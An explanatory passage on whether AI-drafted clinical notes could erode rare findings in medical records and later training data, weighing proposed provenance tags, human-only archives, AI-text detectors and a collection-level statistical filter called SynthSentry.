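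Studies of AI notes in actual use have mostly measured their effects on doctors. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a multi-site study in which doctors spent 13.4 fewer minutes on records for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. It also cites reviews that found invented and missing content in AI notes. Missing content could start the loss of a rare finding, but only if the doctor doesn't restore it and a later model is trained on the note. None of these results shows whether rare findings have become scarcer in the records.

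Hospitals could investigate this by comparing patient notes with evidence that does not depend on the note-writing software, such as laboratory results. If a rare disease appeared as often as before in laboratory results but less often in the notes, the software could be leaving it out.

### Tags, signatures and protected archives

Shih proposes a Data Purity Standard to prevent such a loop. Its first part would require a tag on every record entry written with AI help. The software could watermark the text by hiding a statistical pattern in the choice of words, or attach a digital record of the text's origin. The doctor would review, edit and sign the note as usual, and the system would log its origin automatically.

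The second part would create "Human Vaults", protected archives of signed documents written without generative AI. These would include pathology reports and discharge summaries. Hospitals would use them to train and check future models, and committees would audit them regularly for gaps and bias.

Tags would make it possible to measure how much generated text enters an archive, which is useful even if collapse never occurs. But edits can weaken a watermark, and a digital record of origin may be lost when a doctor copies a sentence into another note. Shih warns that under time pressure, the review before a doctor signs a note could become a formality. Saving the draft beside the signed version would at least show how much the doctor had changed.

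Excluding every tagged note could itself remove rare cases. Suppose a hospital collects 5,000 reports, of which five describe a rare condition and 60% were written with help from AI. Excluding the AI-assisted reports would leave 2,000, with two of the rare cases among them on average and about an 8% chance of none. A note that AI drafted from a real patient's visit may contain information found nowhere else, so it would be better to check such notes than to discard them all.

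An archive of unassisted notes might also represent some patients poorly. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* estimates that, among hospitals using Epic, 70.2% of nonprofits and 28.8% of for-profits have adopted the tools, after adjusting for other differences. New notes written without AI would therefore come disproportionately from for-profit hospitals. Shih recognizes that old human records can also preserve bias, and that the standard would be expensive and reduce the amount of training data.

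### Filtering text without tags

Tags cannot help with generated text already in circulation without them. Developers can use a detector to remove it, but the error rates reported by Visokay and colleagues suggest that this works only partly. Of 1,000 pages in English, about 328 would be generated. The detector would remove 236 of these, along with about 30 pages written by people, and 12.5% of the remaining pages would still be generated.

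The detector did much worse on human pages that combine English with another language, wrongly flagging 28.5% of those from before 2022. A filter meant to protect variety could therefore remove many pages from smaller language communities. Dolezal and colleagues warn that detection can be impossible for very short texts and may become less reliable as models change. They consider text watermarks easy to evade and suggest verifying human authorship instead.

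Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose judging a whole collection before training instead of one document at a time. Their method measures the variety of words, the frequency of rare phrases and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then compares these three figures, written together as f, with those from text older than generative AI:

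$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

Here μ is the average of the figures in the older text, and Σ describes how they vary together. A high score means the collection is unusual, but not necessarily that AI wrote it. Human text with exceptional variety could also score highly, and clinical notes may too, because doctors repeat standard phrases.

Myakala and colleagues tested clinical, legal and programming text separately. A simple threshold produced about four times as many false alarms as intended, while a more careful one came close to the target. Their tests were small, and the generated text did not come from models repeatedly trained on such text. Models fine-tuned on the contaminated collections showed no loss of accuracy from the generated text, so the researchers could not test whether removing it would help. They did find that a filter risked doing harm when it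 removed more text than AI had generated.
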